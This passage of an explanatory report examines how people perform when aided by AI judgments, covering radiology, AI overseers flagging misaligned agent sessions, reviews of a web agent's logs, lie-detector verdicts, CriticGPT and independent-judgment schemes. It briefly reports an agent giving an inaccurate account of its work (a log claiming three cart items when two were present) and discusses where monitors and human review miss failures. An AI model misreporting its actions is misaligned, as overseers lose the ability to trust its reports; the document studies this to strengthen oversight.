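| Radiologist 2, unaided | 0.913 | 96.9% | 48.1% | −0.91 | 74.4% |
| Radiologist 2, aided | 0.937 | 94.6% | 27.1% | −0.50 | 83.7% |

When half of the cases are cancers, accuracy is highest at a c of zero. Radiologist 1's c moved further from zero, and their accuracy fell even though they ranked the scans slightly better. Radiologist 2's c moved closer to zero, and their accuracy rose by nine percentage points. AUC rose for all six radiologists, but the changes in accuracy ranged from −2.7 to +10.5 points. Because these changes varied so much, the average change is hard to distinguish from chance. The 95% interval for the gain in accuracy ran from −2.4 to 11.9 points, so the study doesn't show that accuracy stayed the same.

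The rise in AUC may also overstate how much the radiologists gained. They saw the program's score before giving their own on the same scale, so a radiologist who kept that score would have reproduced the program's ranking. Everyone did the unaided session first, so practice could explain part of the improvement. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the program.

### What happens when the aid is wrong

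The program alone misclassified 33 of the 258 scans. The study reports how many radiologists judged each of those 33 correctly, so readers can calculate the radiologists' accuracy on the other 225.

| | Program right (225 scans) | Program wrong (33 scans) | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 84% | 45% | 79% |
| Radiologists with the program | 91% | 36% | 84% |
| Program alone | 100% | 0% | 87% |

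The program made radiologists more accurate where it was right and less accurate where it was wrong (p = 0.003 for the decline). Their overall accuracy rose because the program was usually right. If they had reacted the same way to a program that was right less than about 58% of the time, it would have lowered their accuracy.

The radiologists were still needed, even though the program had higher accuracy. The program missed at least 12 of the 129 cancers, while the aided radiologists missed about five on average. According to the study, the program also caught five cancers that all six unaided radiologists had missed, but this can't be right, because two of those radiologists missed only four cancers each.

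Results for overseers need the same breakdown, with misses and false alarms reported separately. In an invented example, an AI overseer flags 80 of 100 misaligned sessions. A person working alone catches half of the sessions the AI flags and half of those it misses. When shown the AI's verdicts, the person catches 90% of the sessions it flags but only 20% of those it misses.

| | Caught among the 80 the AI flags | Caught among the 20 the AI misses | Total |
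|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Person with the AI's verdicts | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| AI alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The person's totals alone overstate how much the verdicts help. With the verdicts, the person still catches fewer failures than the AI does alone, and catches six fewer of the failures the AI misses than without them. An overseer who always followed the AI would catch the same 80 failures as the AI and none of those it misses. Even without the verdicts, a person may catch fewer than 10 of the failures the AI misses, because people and AI overseers can miss the same failures, as they did in Anthropic's approval experiment.

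### Three small studies of people checking an agent

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, a system that browses the web for its user and logs every step.

In the first study, participants reviewed the agent's unmodified log. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. On another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, though the cart held two.

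The second study tested three kinds of summary. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks also differed between summaries, which may explain the differences in these rates. The participants' reasons are more informative than the rates, because those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can carry out a step of a sensible plan badly, and a flowchart of the plan won't show the error.

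For the third study, the researchers linked a checklist to the full log. Twelve new participants judged eight finished tasks, four with the original log and four with the new interface. Half of the tasks had wrong answers. In the table, Hedges' g is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

| | Original log | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
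|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers whether they used the original log or the new interface. Accuracy was higher with the new interface only because they rejected no correct answers with it, compared with two with the original log.

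So few judgments can't show that the interface left detection unchanged. Even if all the judgments were independent, the 95% interval for the change in hit rate would run from about −28 to +28 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 69%, researchers would need about 160 judgments of wrong answers under each condition instead of 24, and more than the four different wrong answers used in this study. The time saving could be due to chance. The interval for the difference in confidence barely excludes zero, and it treats 22 missed errors as independent although they came from at most 12 people.

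Although the study was small, it suggests one way a review tool might fail. The new interface showed a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent reported meeting, even when the agent was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these marks contributed to the misplaced confidence. The researchers prepared the marks by hand, but an automatic tool that relied on the agent's log would also mark unmet requirements as met.

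### AI verdicts on true and false statements

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, tested whether people make good use of an AI's verdict. Each of 373 participants read ten accounts, half of them deceptive, of events such as surgery or a car accident. Each account came with a verdict and a confidence level attributed to a fictitious AI lie detector. The researchers told participants that the detector was either 89% or 54% accurate and made its verdicts match that figure.

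| | AUC of participants with the verdicts | AUC of the verdicts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Weak detector | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Participants did worse than the accurate detector, and their slight advantage over the weak one could be due to chance. The experiment had no unaided group, so it couldn't show how much the verdicts helped. The accurate detector's verdicts probably helped a great deal, because people judging written statements usually perform at about chance level.

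Participants mainly resisted the detector's accusations. On a 100-point scale, they moved its verdicts of deception an average of 19 points towards "truthful," but its verdicts of truthfulness only 5 points the other way. Loconte and colleagues emphasize that people deviated most from the most confident accusations. This is weaker evidence of an aversion to confidence than it seems, because someone who ignored the detector and always answered "probably truthful" would also deviate most from those accusations, which lie at the far end of the scale.

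Doubting accusations reduced accuracy in this experiment because half of the accounts were deceptive. Doubting them would make more sense if lies were rare, because most accusations would then be false, even those from the accurate detector.

### AI critics for code

An AI can also point to specific errors it has found, which people can check. In an early example from OpenAI, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to write comments on code from ChatGPT. To create known errors, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe them. The contractors also had to check that an existing AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs harder for AI to find.

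Contractors inserted bugs into programs, and CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of them than other contractors did, even though those contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with natural errors, raters preferred the AI's critique to a person's 63% of the time. That test set included only errors that somebody had already noticed, so it left out the ones people tend to overlook.

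In the aided condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. Contractors working this way caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. They often deleted comments but more rarely added any, so they helped mainly by removing CriticGPT's false alarms and much less by finding bugs it had missed.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that reviewers with CriticGPT outperformed those without it 60% of the time, a modest advantage, since 50% would mean no difference. OpenAI planned to give such critics to the people who rate its models' answers for training. Since then, AI has taken over more of the decisions in oversight. Claude Code's AI overseer blocks commands without asking anyone, and OpenAI's monitor selects the coding sessions that people review.

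### Combining independent judgments

People can't lean on an AI's verdict if they don't see it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a rule they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

The researchers applied this rule to ten existing datasets with about 41,000 human judgments, on tasks ranging from detecting skin cancer to detecting fake videos. In all ten, the rule was 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. It required a second person in 20% to 49% of cases.

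To explain the difference, Berger and colleagues treat taking advice as a detection task in which the person tries to detect correct advice, and accepting advice counts as a "yes." When the AI disagreed with them, people accepted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of 0.43, which means people could barely tell good advice from bad, and a c of 0.63, which means they leaned towards ignoring both.

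The person and the AI disagree on about 34 of 100 typical cases. The AI is right in 21 of these and the person in 13. People who see the AI's advice end up with the right answer in about 17 or 18 of the 34. In the tree, the second person sides with the AI in 71% of the cases where it is right and with the first person in 47% of the cases where that person is right, which gives about 21 right answers.

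The model predicts when each method should do better. Let h be a person's accuracy and a the AI's, and suppose that their errors are independent. If people accept a share r of correct opposing advice and a share w of wrong opposing advice,

accuracy with advice = ha + h(1 − a)(1 − w) + (1 − h)ar

accuracy of the tree = ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a

One dataset asked people to pick out fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. These figures imply an accuracy of 69% for the tree. They imply 64% for advice if people who disagree with the AI accept its correct advice at the average rate of 34% and its wrong advice at the average rate of 20%. In the actual data, the tree beat plain advice by 6.6 points. But when people also learned how accurate the AI was, advice beat the tree by 6 points, presumably because they followed it more often.

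Always following the AI would have given 87% accuracy. People could hardly detect deception on this task, so their involvement mostly made the results less accurate than the AI's own judgments. This result supports reducing human involvement only if the AI stays accurate on new material, and the test used the same kind of reviews the AI had learned from.

The tree is also weakest when the AI is wrong. In those cases, it was 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than people alone. If the AI misses a failure, the tree catches it only if both people do. In the invented example, where a person catches half of the failures, the tree would catch 5 of the 20 that the AI missed and 65 of the 100 overall. A company could instead stop an action if either the AI or a person working independently flags it. That would catch 90 failures, but the company would have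 to handle false alarms from both.

### Testing a tool for overseers

A study of a review tool needs enough cases that the tool gets wrong. If an AI overseer misses 10% of misaligned sessions, a study with 80 of them would include only about eight that it missed. Researchers could instead choose 40 sessions that it catches and 40 that it misses, then weight the results to match the real proportions. If people using the tool caught 90% of the first group and 20% of the second, their overall hit rate would be

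0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83%

The unweighted average, 55%, would make the tool look much worse than it is. Researchers can use the same approach on acceptable sessions to measure how many of the tool's false alarms people correctly dismiss. The drawback is that people may stop trusting a tool that is wrong so often. Researchers can limit this by not revealing during the study whether the tool was right.

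Researchers can avoid the memory problem described earlier by giving each overseer one set of sessions with the tool and a different set without it, or by asking for a first answer before showing the tool's verdict. They can also measure the tool's influence directly by showing different overseers the same session with opposite verdicts, one of them invented. Invented verdicts can't replace the tool's real errors, though, because the real errors may occur in sessions that also confuse people.

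A new version of the tool, or of the agent it monitors, can change which failures the tool misses. Researchers then have to find those failures and test overseers on them.
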